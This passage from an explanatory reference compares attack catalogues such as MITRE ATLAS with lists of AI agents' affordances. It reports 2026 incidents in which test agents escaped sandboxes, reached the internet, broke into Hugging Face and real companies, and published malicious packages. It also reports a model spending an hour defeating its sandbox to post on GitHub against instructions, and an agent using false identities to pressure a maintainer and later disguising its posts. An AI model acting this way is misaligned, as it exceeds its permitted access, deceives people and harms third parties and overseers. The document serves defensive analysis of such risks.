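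The correlation between the number of techniques an actor used and its risk score is only 0.27. Squared, that means the number of techniques accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in scores. The median actor used 16 techniques. The most dangerous one, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, scored 100 and used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, but several low-risk actors used more than 30.

GTG-1002 broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-source hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving tools to a model. Claude Code then ran commands, interpreted the results and decided what to do next, from scouting a target to stealing its data. ATT&CK had identifiers for steps such as logging in to another machine remotely or packing up the collected files, but none for a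 model choosing and carrying out the whole sequence without a person. A table of the group's techniques could therefore look exactly the same if human hackers had typed every command.

The argument about orchestration rests mostly on this one group. It is also slightly circular, because the score includes the model's contribution, so an actor who gives the model more of the work will tend to score higher whatever the outcome. Still, the break-ins were real, and a count of techniques would not have singled out the group behind them.

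The techniques people used were more informative. Only 54 of the 832 actors used Claude for lateral movement (getting from one compromised machine to others). Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all actors, and Guru and colleagues found no better marker of high risk. Stealing stored credentials and planting web shells (hidden programs for controlling a web server) were also several times more common among the highest-risk actors than in the whole group. ATT&CK already names all these techniques, and a defender can look for many of them in logs.

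The fixed names also made it possible to measure change. Between the first and second halves of the year, observations of account discovery rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Attackers seem to have used Claude somewhat less for preparation and somewhat more inside networks they had already entered. Over the same period, the share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%, although Guru and colleagues note that better detection may explain some of the increase.

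MITRE could fill the gap by giving orchestration its own identifiers. Guru and colleagues suggest new categories that cut across the existing ones, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK might change. MITRE made a similar change when it built F3, a catalogue of financial fraud based on ATT&CK. It added two tactics, Positioning and Monetization, because ATT&CK had no category for how fraudsters prepare accounts and turn what they steal into usable money.

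Some tools also show how techniques connect. Attack Flow, a project listed in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid* (2026), lets defenders represent an entire attack, including actions and conditions. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) explains that the ATLAS team found chokepoints in the OpenClaw attacks by drawing the flow of the attack as well as mapping the techniques. A single entry on prompt injection or stolen credentials could not have shown that several attacks depended on the same step.

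A flow diagram therefore solves much of the problem, but it may still omit who or what chose each step, and how quickly. Those details matter because a defender may have hours to respond to a human team but far less time to respond to an agent. Anthropic is developing its own detection signals for multistep autonomous execution and for a model's decisions to change course, because these don't fit neatly into MITRE's catalogue.

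### What a coverage score measures

A company choosing between lists will want to know how much each one covers. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. They published the scores in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, which they submitted to NIST in response to a request for information. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. But they also write that no framework covers a majority of any single category of threats, which seems impossible if OWASP covers nearly two thirds of all the threats.

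The scoring probably explains it. Nguyen and colleagues scored each framework on each threat using a three-point scale and treat an average of 2 as the minimum to expect. The category with the worst coverage averaged 1.231. These figures suggest that the scale runs from 1 to 3, with 1 for a threat that a framework addresses barely or not at all. If OWASP's 65.3% is its average score divided by the maximum, its average is 0.653 × 3, or about 1.96, slightly below the expected minimum of 2.

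On such a scale, a framework that ignored all 193 threats would still get 1 out of 3, or 33%. Measuring from the bottom of the scale is more natural and gives (1.96 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1), or about 48%. That is less than half, though for every category to be below half as well, most of OWASP's category scores would have to be very close to 48%. Nguyen and colleagues may instead count a threat as covered only when it gets the top score. A framework that got a 2 on nearly everything would then average almost 2 without fully covering any threat. On either reading, OWASP's score does not mean that it covers 65% of the threats.

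A bigger problem is how the yardstick was made. Nguyen and colleagues first assembled an 86-chapter description of how modern agent systems work. They then prompted a generative AI model to list threats to each component and connection from an attacker's perspective, and to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI models that keep no memory. This produced about 1,700 candidates, which they organized into 193 main threats in nine categories. The abstract mentions validation by "domain experts", but the method section describes an initial review by one professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI.

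Some of the entries overlap. One covers tools that run invisibly when a user accepts an inline suggestion, or whose output appears in a chat without showing which tool produced it. Two later entries cover these problems separately. If each entry gets its own score, how well a framework covers invisible tool use counts more than once.

The study can show what OWASP or ATLAS lacks compared with this list of 193 threats, and Nguyen and colleagues found five that no framework covered. But it can't show what all threat lists leave out, because it measures the frameworks against another threat list. If neither the model nor the reviewer thought of a threat, missing it did not lower any framework's score. Drafting the list with AI probably made it longer and more systematic than a small group could have managed alone, but people's earlier writing about attacks likely shaped the model's suggestions.

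The list also includes risks that aren't attacks. One entry concerns agents with more than 20 tools, which tests show can choose the wrong tool up to half the time. The category with the lowest average, 1.231, is non-determinism, which includes an agent's planning diverging unpredictably, and this can happen without an attacker. The low score therefore modestly supports the idea that existing frameworks are weak on accidents, although the score is an imperfect measure. Data leakage, with the next-lowest average at 1.340, is harder to interpret this way because it can result from either an accident or an attack.

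### Covered on paper

Security teams usually use "coverage" to mean whether their software would detect an attack. Many teams show this on a heatmap, a copy of MITRE's ATT&CK grid with each technique colored green if they have a detection rule for it and red if they don't. In a 2020 survey that Virkud and colleagues cite, 57% of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked.

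Virkud and colleagues tested whether this was sensible by examining the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as they stood in October 2022. The products had rules for 48% to 55% of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. When the researchers excluded rules that the products rated as low or medium risk, which analysts are less likely to act on, coverage fell to about 25%.

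Full coverage wasn't realistic. Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Some techniques happen outside a company's machines, for example on social media, and others look so much like normal work that a rule would constantly raise false alarms.

A technique also counts as covered if it has even one narrow rule. For example, Splunk uses the broad technique Remote Services to label a rule that looks for RDPWInst.exe, a program people can abuse for remote access. An attacker who logs in remotely with a different tool could avoid that rule. The products also labelled the same threats differently. Virkud and colleagues compared 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that appeared by name in at least two sets of rules. They found overlapping rules with different ATT&CK labels, all of them defensible. They concluded that ATT&CK is useful for explaining alerts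 but poor for measuring how much a product can detect.

MITRE itself now makes a similar argument. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) proposes counting "implementations", the distinct ways to carry out a technique. For example, an attacker could make a Windows computer run a program at a set time by using the PowerShell scripting tool, editing the Registry directly or using the schtasks.exe command. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, the company's implementation coverage is 2/8, but the heatmap shows the same green as it would if the rules detected all eight.

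Feffer also judges each rule by its robustness, which is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid setting it off, and its precision, which is how well it separates malicious activity from normal work. The two can easily conflict. A rule that looks for one exact file name may rarely give a false alarm, but an attacker can avoid it by renaming the file. A rule that looks for something every attacker must do is harder to avoid, but it may also go off whenever an administrator does the same thing.

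MITRE has applied these measures in two case studies. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 rules from the public Sigma collection and concluded that labelling rules with ATT&CK techniques doesn't reveal the depth or quality of the coverage. In a follow-up on the hacking group Volt Typhoon, MITRE showed that high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in the rules themselves.

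MITRE developed these measures for attacks on ordinary computers, but the office assistant's company could use the same reasoning. Suppose the company colours Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation green because it gets an alert whenever the assistant emails an outside address. The instruction hidden in an invoice could also make the assistant leak confidential data by putting it into a web search, writing it to a document that outsiders can open, or uploading it with a script, and the alert would miss all three.

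The company's rule could also be poor. If it looked for the exact words "forward every confidential message", an attacker could get round it by rephrasing the instruction. An alert for every outside email would be much harder to avoid when sending information by email. But if the assistant also writes to suppliers every day, most alerts would be about ordinary business, and staff would probably start ignoring them.

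Implementation counts are also incomplete, because they include only the methods that somebody already knows. Feffer and her colleagues built MITRE's catalogue from examples in ATT&CK and an existing collection of security tests, using a language model to break them into steps. Detecting eight out of eight would therefore cover every implementation in the catalogue, but an attacker might find a ninth. For the assistant, the company could at least check its count of four against the tools and accounts it has connected, and look for any other way to send or write data.

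## What lists of affordances show and what they hide

The company counted four ways to leak mail by looking at what it had connected to the assistant, and an affordance list is mainly a record of such connections. It shows how far a failure could reach, whatever the cause. If the assistant can write to every folder on the work server, the company can estimate the worst case without deciding whether a clumsy script, a hidden instruction or the model's own aims would be the most likely cause. The company can also see which access to remove. The assistant needs only one folder for the monthly invoices, so the company can make the others read-only for the assistant's account. This protects them from all three causes, unless the assistant finds a way to change its own access.

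Three sets of incidents that came to light in summer 2026 are a good test of such lists, because AI agents acted against real organizations and people without being told to. All three happened during cybersecurity tests, in which testers gave agents hacking exercises and switched off the usual filters against misuse. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), finds that in every case some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Meta's models have also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

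The agents' task was to break into something, so the incidents provide little evidence about how often an office assistant would do the same. They are more useful for judging whether a list of the agents' access would have warned the testers.

### Package downloads at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to ExploitGym, a very difficult set of hacking exercises they were working on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the access the company had intended the models to have. Each agent worked in a sandbox, and for many tasks it had no internet access and no way to contact other agents. It could install software packages through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. An affordance list for these agents might have had two lines, "run code" and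 "install packages".

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory, the package service, asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The agents did this without hacking, using a shared login that OpenAI had given them for downloading packages. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet through Artifactory.

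OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after the agents caused an outage. The security tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board and were online again. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. It later reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to IST.

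A careful affordance list could have predicted the message board. The shared login let agents write as well as read, so the second line should have been "install packages, and store text where other agents can find it". A list couldn't have included the agents' route to the internet, because it depended on flaws in Artifactory that OpenAI didn't know about. But someone could have asked what Artifactory itself could reach and found that it had access to the internet, where it got the packages.

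Affordance lists could be improved with little extra work by recording what each connected service can reach, as well as what the agent can reach. For example, the office assistant's mail connector may run on a machine that is also connected to the payroll database. The assistant can't use that connection today, but it could if it gained control of the machine.

OpenAI first responded largely by cutting access. It removed Artifactory completely from this research environment and, at first, blocked all outbound network traffic from it. It also found that its newer monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A list of affordances would have suggested the cuts in access but not the monitoring.

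Someone also has to act on what a list or a monitor reveals. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and getting disallowed internet access. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory in this way, and the on-call staff advised the responders that they didn't need to stop it.

### The same access with a stronger model

The office assistant's unpatched server became more dangerous when the company switched to a better model. Something similar happened in a separate, real case at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Its task, based on a public benchmark, was to improve the training of a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, an office chat service, but the benchmark's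 instructions ask people to submit results on GitHub. The sandbox should have blocked access to GitHub, but the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its results there.

Earlier models had been less persistent. They found no weakness and gave up on the GitHub submission. OpenAI made this comparison about the GitHub submission, but IST applies it to the Hugging Face intrusion.

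The affordance lists for the earlier models and the new model could have been identical, even though the new model was more likely to get out. The difference was partly skill and partly propensity, since a model that stops at the first obstacle may have had the skill to get past it. Persistence also mattered in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

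People who favour affordance lists can answer that a list should describe the worst case. If a company assumes that the model will use all its access as skilfully as possible, a better model can't surprise the company. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) similarly says that the environment for its own tests must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

This is a good rule for access that a company knows about and can remove. It doesn't help with the sandbox, because OpenAI believed the sandbox already blocked the route to GitHub. If a company assumed that a strong enough model will get through any single barrier, it would have to list nearly everything on the network. It is more practical to review the list and the barriers whenever the model changes, even if its tools stay the same.

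### Internet access that nobody had listed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organizations.

In all six runs, the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built these tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither knew about the connection until the review. Claude's task was to find a secret on a fictional company's computers, and the prompts didn't limit where it could look.

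In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything.

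A team that wrote an affordance list from the prompts or the agreed design would have wrongly put "no internet access" at the top. The inventory was still unreliable afterwards. Anthropic's first review covered the runs in which it believed Claude could have got online, but it missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as severe.

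An organization can avoid much of this trouble by testing what an agent can access instead of relying on a design document. A short program inside the sandbox that tried to open a few ordinary websites would have shown that the machines were online. Anthropic thinks that carefully checking every internet path before the tests would have helped. The office assistant's company could log in with the assistant's account and see which folders open, which addresses the mail server accepts and which other machines respond.

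Such checks find only the access that someone thinks to try, but they are better than trusting the documentation. An attack list wouldn't have helped Anthropic either, because a team that was sure the machines were offline would have crossed out every attack that needs the internet.

### One entry for the whole internet

In the British incident, the testers had chosen to allow internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed to download tools for their task, and that the institute wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task.

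Most of these actions came from one sustained effort by an agent running Mythos 5 to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

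"Internet access" was a correct entry for these agents but almost useless as a warning, because it covers downloading a tool, reading a web page, opening an account, proposing a change to someone's software and writing to a stranger. AISI had downloading tools in mind, and says it did not anticipate agents using the connection to act against real people.

More specific entries might have helped the institute notice this. A reviewer who reads "can write to members of the public under any name" will probably ask why a test of hacking skill requires it. AISI drew a similar conclusion and is adding detailed network controls to these tests, which its other evaluations already had. It also now requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. By October, open internet access was no longer standard in its cyber testing, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment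 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Splitting an entry works best when the team can also enforce the split. GitHub is a normal place to download tools, but the agent also proposed its malicious code there. A rule that allows or blocks the whole site can't separate downloading tools from proposing code. The institute would need a read-only connection or a store of approved tools inside the test environment. OpenAI's package service was meant to be such a store, so using a store has its own risks.

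A team also can't divide its list too finely, because the number of combinations to check rises so quickly. One reasonable compromise is to split an entry wherever it mixes reading with writing, or machines with people. In the British tests, either split would have separated the downloads from the messages to the maintainer.

AISI's report also describes a judgement that went out of date. The institute had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

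### Access that agents obtain for themselves

Even a measured and detailed list describes an agent's access at only one moment. In all three sets of incidents, the agents ended up with access that nobody had given them.

Mythos 5's malicious package is the clearest example of an agent gaining affordances during a run. To publish the package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, the agent needed an account, which required an email address. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number that it could use to register an email address. Then it found a free email service, opened the PyPI account and published the package. One of the systems that ran the package belonged to a security company and leaked the company's login details, which the agent used to get into the company's database. Even a perfect inventory of affordances at the start of the run would have included internet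 access but not an email address, a PyPI account or a way into a security company's database.

At OpenAI, agents passed new access to each other. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the message board for the others. OpenAI could not have put these logins in any inventory, because they belonged to strangers. Axios reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. During the clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

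In the British tests, one agent left public notes on GitHub explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Access can therefore outlast the agent that obtained it, and a list of the next agent's tools would not have shown that access.

Sharkey and colleagues' idea of reachable capabilities covers all this in principle, but nobody can write out every chain of steps. OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses, credentials and permissions into routes that people may miss when they assess each item separately. The rules on combined access address the same problem, but here the agent creates or finds some of the parts as it works.

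These chains tend to begin with an ordinary affordance that belongs on the list. Mythos 5 could not have opened a PyPI account if its machine had really been offline. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A company can therefore list "can create accounts" and "can read places where people leave passwords" as separate affordances, and give them more attention than they seem to need.

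A company can also keep the list up to date while the agent works. The office assistant's company could set an alert for any new account in the assistant's name and make the assistant's logins expire after each job. These steps would not catch a login the assistant found in an old email and used quietly, but they would shorten the time most new access stayed useful.

### Harm that needs no tool

Some attacks on AI systems don't involve an agent doing anything. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key, a code that lets software use a paid service, from METR and used up a substantial amount of its credit with AI providers. In May, METR noticed attackers probing its public servers. METR describes both events as near-misses and believes the attackers got no sensitive information (METR, 2026). A list of what METR's agents could do would not have included either event.

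Model theft is a more serious case. Someone who copies a model's weights can connect the copy to any tools they like, and the original owner's limits on email and code don't apply. Poisoned training data is another. An attacker plants material in the text a developer trains on so that the model later misbehaves in some situation, perhaps when a particular phrase appears in its input. This attack can succeed months before anyone connects the model to a mailbox.

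Affordance lists are still useful against poisoned training data, because a poisoned model has to act through its tools. If the mail server rejects outside addresses, the model can't email secrets to an outsider, whatever happened in training. ARC also has an entry for the use of a compromised model.

The omission of theft from affordance lists is harder to defend. The owner has to protect the weights and keys with ordinary security, and an attack list or an inventory of valuable assets is a better guide for that. The only defense is that affordance lists were never meant for this job, which is true, but ATLAS's omission of accidents could be defended the same way.

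An affordance list that covers only tools and logins misses the harm an AI can do through conversation. A chatbot with no tools would have an empty list, but it can still encourage a desperate person to hurt themselves, coach someone through a crime or talk a pensioner into a ruinous investment. The harm occurs when users act on what it writes.

The simplest fix is to count talking to people as an affordance, as ARC does. But this entry is even coarser than "internet access", because every chatbot has it. A company can't remove it and still have a chatbot, though it can slightly limit who uses the service, for instance by keeping children off it. Beyond that, the danger depends on what the model tends to write, so the company needs to test the model's behaviour. The British incident shows that what a model writes also matters for agents with tools, since the false identities were useful only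 because the agent could write persuasively to the maintainer.

### Likelihood and the defence-planning dispute

A bare list of affordances also leaves out how likely each harm is. With a long enough chain of events, someone can imagine almost any affordance leading to disaster. The office assistant's company can see that running code might destroy a project folder and that sending email might expose a contract, but the list doesn't help the company decide which risk to deal with first.

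American defence planners had a related dispute after 2001. In the 1990s, the Pentagon had planned its forces largely around fighting two major wars at nearly the same time, usually against Iraq and North Korea. The Quadrennial Defense Review of September 2001, published under Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, called this approach "threat-based" and proposed a "capabilities-based" one, which would focus more on how an enemy might fight than on who the enemy was or where the war would happen. The review argued that the United States couldn't know which country or group would threaten it decades later, but could anticipate the kinds of weapons and methods it might face.

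One objection to capabilities-based planning is that planners who don't name an enemy can't easily say how much is enough. Nearly every ship or aircraft would be useful against some conceivable opponent, so each military service can justify buying what it already wanted. Paul Davis, a RAND Corporation analyst and a leading advocate of the approach, defined it in a way that partly answers this objection. Under his definition, planners prepare for a wide range of circumstances but have to choose within a budget. They still use scenarios, only more of them. The 2001 review also took threats into account, since it continued to size American forces partly for two overlapping major conflicts.

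An affordance list has the same attraction as the Pentagon's new approach, because a company can use it without guessing who will attack, and the same weakness when money or staff are short. The comparison is loose because the Pentagon was deciding what to buy against enemies whose abilities it didn't control, while the company controls most of its agent's access and can often remove some of it with almost no downside. If processing the invoices doesn't require open web search, the company can switch it off without estimating the likelihood of abuse. It needs likelihoods mainly for the affordances the job requires, such as reading the mailbox, where every restriction has a downside.

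The testing incidents show how much those likelihoods depend on things outside the list. All seven models in the British tests had internet access, but Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. The percentages are rough because the runs weren't independent, since later agents picked up accounts that an earlier one had left, and because AISI had set up some of the tasks wrongly, which made them harder. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

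Results also differed widely in more controlled experiments. Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation. In one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

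A company also can't determine how likely an attack is by asking the model what it would do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of the British test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

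A company can add a likelihood column to its affordance list, as ARC does with its scores from 1 to 5. It then has to revise the scores when the model, the instructions or the monitoring changes, even if the agent's access stays the same. For attacks by outsiders, it also needs to know what attackers have tried and how well it worked, and much of that evidence is in the attack lists.

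## Which kind of list copes better with new attacks

Attack lists are a good record of what attackers have tried, but a company also has to worry about what they will try next. Some people think affordance lists are better for this. Khoo and colleagues make part of the case when they warn that separate rules for each tool would soon be obsolete. Willison makes another part when he argues that restricting an agent's access is safer than trying to filter out malicious text. Put together, the argument goes like this:

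1. An agent can do harm only by using an affordance.
2. Affordances are fewer than attacks and change more slowly.
3. A limit on an affordance works whatever the attack.
4. So a list of affordances prepares a company for new attacks better than a list of attacks does.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't quite follow, because it is about lists and the last premise is about limits. A company can write an excellent affordance list and limit nothing. It can also find a good limit in an attack list, since ATLAS links its entry on leaking data through an agent's tools to advice on permissions. The argument also assumes that people who start from affordances are more likely to choose the right limits, which is plausible, but ARC's designers have not tested it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports limits on access more strongly than it supports affordance lists.

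### Harm and affordances

An affordance is any way an agent can act on the world, so almost by definition, an agent does harm through an affordance. The main exceptions are harms in which the agent does nothing, such as the theft of a model's weights. A written list of affordances can also miss access that an agent gains as it works.

This claim is too safe to predict much. Every burglar needs a way into the building, but a list of doors and windows doesn't tell the owner which one a burglar will choose. The owner can still lock them all, which is roughly what the argument recommends. That works less well when the business has to keep a door open all day, just as the office assistant's company has to keep using the shared mailbox.

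### Counting attacks and affordances

Affordances seem to be fewer than attack types. ARC has 13 capabilities, while ATLAS has about a hundred techniques. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 40 attack techniques and 112 subtechniques. It leaves out "procedures", the specific instructions and tools for carrying out a technique, because there are too many of them, and they change too fast, for a full catalogue to be worth the effort.

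But this compares broad headings with detailed ones, and attack lists have broad headings too. Chang and colleagues sort their techniques under 19 attacker objectives, and ATLAS has 16 tactics, both close to ARC's 13. These headings also change slowly. ATLAS gained only one tactic in autumn 2025, when MITRE added Lateral Movement. Affordance lists grow quickly once a team separates reading from writing or checks combinations. A list seems to stay short and stable mainly because its headings are broad, whether they name attacks or affordances.

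A particular agent's affordances can also change quickly. Users of OpenClaw, the open-source agent system, extend their agents with "skills", packages they can download from a public registry. Installing five skills in an afternoon may give an agent several new ways to act, even though its ARC capabilities stay the same. New kinds of affordance also appear. ARC includes controlling a computer's mouse and keyboard, which few people would have listed for a language model in 2022.

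Whichever list is shorter, affordance lists have the advantage that a company can find out what its own agents' affordances are. It chose most of the connections, can test them, and can require notice when they change, whereas attackers don't announce their new methods. The testing incidents of summer 2026 showed that even AI developers can get their own inventories wrong, but they could have checked them.

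### What ATLAS's growth measures

ATLAS's recent growth seems to show that attackers are developing methods faster than people can list them. MITRE's release notes list 66 techniques for September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI that cites MITRE's changelog, lists 84 for November, which is 27% more after about two months.

Many of the 18 techniques added in that time were old methods. If attackers had invented them all in that period, keeping an attack list up to date would be close to hopeless. The July 2026 data from MITRE (2026) lists each entry's creation date and any counterpart in ATT&CK. MITRE created entries for at least 15 of the techniques between 27 October and 25 November 2025. Six of these have ATT&CK counterparts, including OS Credential Dumping (taking passwords from a computer's operating system) and Process Discovery (finding out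 which programs are running). Attackers used both long before AI agents existed, and MITRE added them because they also help people attack AI systems.

The other nine have no ATT&CK counterpart, though not all of them are new. In its entry on deepfakes, MITRE notes that people have long been able to manipulate media. The delay between an attack and its entry varies a lot. MITRE created a sub-technique called Call Chains in March 2026 and cites a paper from September 2023. MITRE was much quicker to add AI Service API, which covers attackers who hide their communications in an AI service's normal traffic. That entry dates from 24 December 2025, about seven weeks after the Microsoft report it cites.

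Some of the growth reflects more work on the catalogue rather than new attacks. Cunningham and Dotter describe a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that helped MITRE develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. The project also made it easier for outsiders to propose entries.

Late cataloguing is still a weakness of attack lists, because for a company that relies on ATLAS alone, an old attack without an entry is as dangerous as a new one. But it is easier to fix than the failure to anticipate new attacks, since MITRE can catalogue known attacks faster, as it has tried to do with monthly releases, but can't list attacks nobody has thought of.

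### The OpenClaw cases

In early 2026, MITRE investigated four cases involving OpenClaw. In each, security researchers had found or demonstrated a weakness, so the cases show what was possible rather than what criminals did. MITRE reports discovering seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". But it also says that all the techniques were fairly mature and had already been demonstrated or used elsewhere, so the seven were new to ATLAS but probably not to attackers. Sundar describes the novelty as "new exploit execution paths", which suggests that the main change was in how attackers could combine techniques.

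The cases allow a rough retrospective test. Suppose a company was running OpenClaw at the start of 2026 and had two lists as they stood at the end of 2025. One contains MITRE's ATLAS entries. The other is ARC's list of 13 capabilities, with its draft risk register and controls. The scores below are this reference's own illustration, not a published result. "Fit" means the list's entries describe the main steps of the case. "Control" means those entries include a measure that would have prevented the case or greatly reduced the harm.

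| Case, with MITRE's date | ATLAS: fit | ATLAS: control | ARC: fit | ARC: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control panels open to the internet (25 January) | Good | Partial | Poor | Partial |
| Malicious skill in a public registry (26 January) | Good | Partial | Good | Good |
| Takeover after one click on a link (1 February) | Partial | None | Poor | Partial |
| Remote control through a web page (3 February) | Good | Good | Good | Good |

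The control scores matter more, because a vague entry fits everything. In all four cases, the researchers could get code or commands to run on the victim's system, so ARC's heading "code execution" would fit them all. It would also fit most of the accidents a coding agent could have. The table doesn't count matches this loose.

ATLAS described the cases better. MITRE found that prompt injection, calls to an agent's tools and changes to an agent's configuration were especially common in them, and ATLAS had entries for all three by the end of September 2025. Its gaps were in details such as breaking out of a sandbox or using someone's agent as a remote control, for which MITRE didn't create entries until 30 January 2026.

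ATLAS did less well on controls. In the one-click case, the attacker could change the agent's settings, switch off its requests for confirmation and leave the sandbox. MITRE's February report lists the mitigations for these steps as "Still Under Investigation". The scores may overstate how well ATLAS did, because they count every control in that report, including some that may be newer than the frozen list.

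ARC's clearest success was with the malicious skill. Its register already had an entry for tool poisoning, with two mandatory controls that required companies to use only tool servers from trusted developers and to try untested ones in a sandbox. Khoo and colleagues wrote these rules for a different kind of connector, but a company could easily have applied them to skills. MITRE added its AI Agent Tool Poisoning technique on 30 March 2026, two months after the case, although its broader supply chain entry already covered the main steps. The sandbox test would have been the safer of ARC's two controls, because the researchers showed that flaws in the skill registry could make a skill look trustworthy. Their own skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

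This is only partly a success for sorting by affordance, because ARC isn't a pure affordance list. Tool poisoning is an attack, and ARC lists it under an agent's components, not its capabilities. In the web page case, ARC's closest entry is also named after an attack, prompt injection via malicious websites. But ARC's most useful control for that case is attached to code execution. That control, running the agent's code in isolation with the network blocked by default, would probably have cut the hijacked agent off from the attacker's server.

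ARC did worst on the open control panels. A researcher found hundreds of them on the public internet and could read the passwords and keys for connected services in OpenClaw's configuration file. The agent didn't have to do anything, so the theft didn't involve any of its affordances. ARC's advice to give agents minimal permissions would have made the stolen keys less useful to a thief, but the direct remedy was to take the panels off the internet. ATLAS had an entry for exactly this kind of theft, though the controls MITRE links to it are also about permissions.

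The small differences between the two control columns are weak evidence, because there are only four cases and another scorer could reasonably change several of these hindsight judgements. MITRE's description of OpenClaw's weaknesses is more informative. A single agent could have full access to the file system, hold credentials and communicate over the network, and nobody had to approve destructive operations. The same agent also read untrusted content. A company could have written all this down on the day it installed OpenClaw, without knowing about any of the four attacks, and Meta's Rule of Two would have required a person or some other reliable check to supervise the agent.

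### Practitioners' votes and recorded incidents

OWASP had far more cases to draw on when it published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. Cyber Security News reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and records of AI harms, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The ranking gave about 75% of the weight to practitioners' votes on the risks and about 25% to the incident data. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) gives no exact figures in its announcement, but also describes testing practitioners' judgement against thousands of real incidents.

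Excessive Agency, the entry about giving a system more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. Prompt injection stayed first, though it would not have reached the top ten based on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

Excessive Agency, an affordance entry, and prompt injection, an attack entry, are both broad, and both have lasted in OWASP's list. Excessive Agency was in the 2025 edition and became more important as companies gave their systems more access, without needing a new name. OWASP kept prompt injection too, and widened its scope to cover agents, as the security vendor Invicti notes. The rise of Excessive Agency therefore may not show that affordance lists cope better with new attacks.

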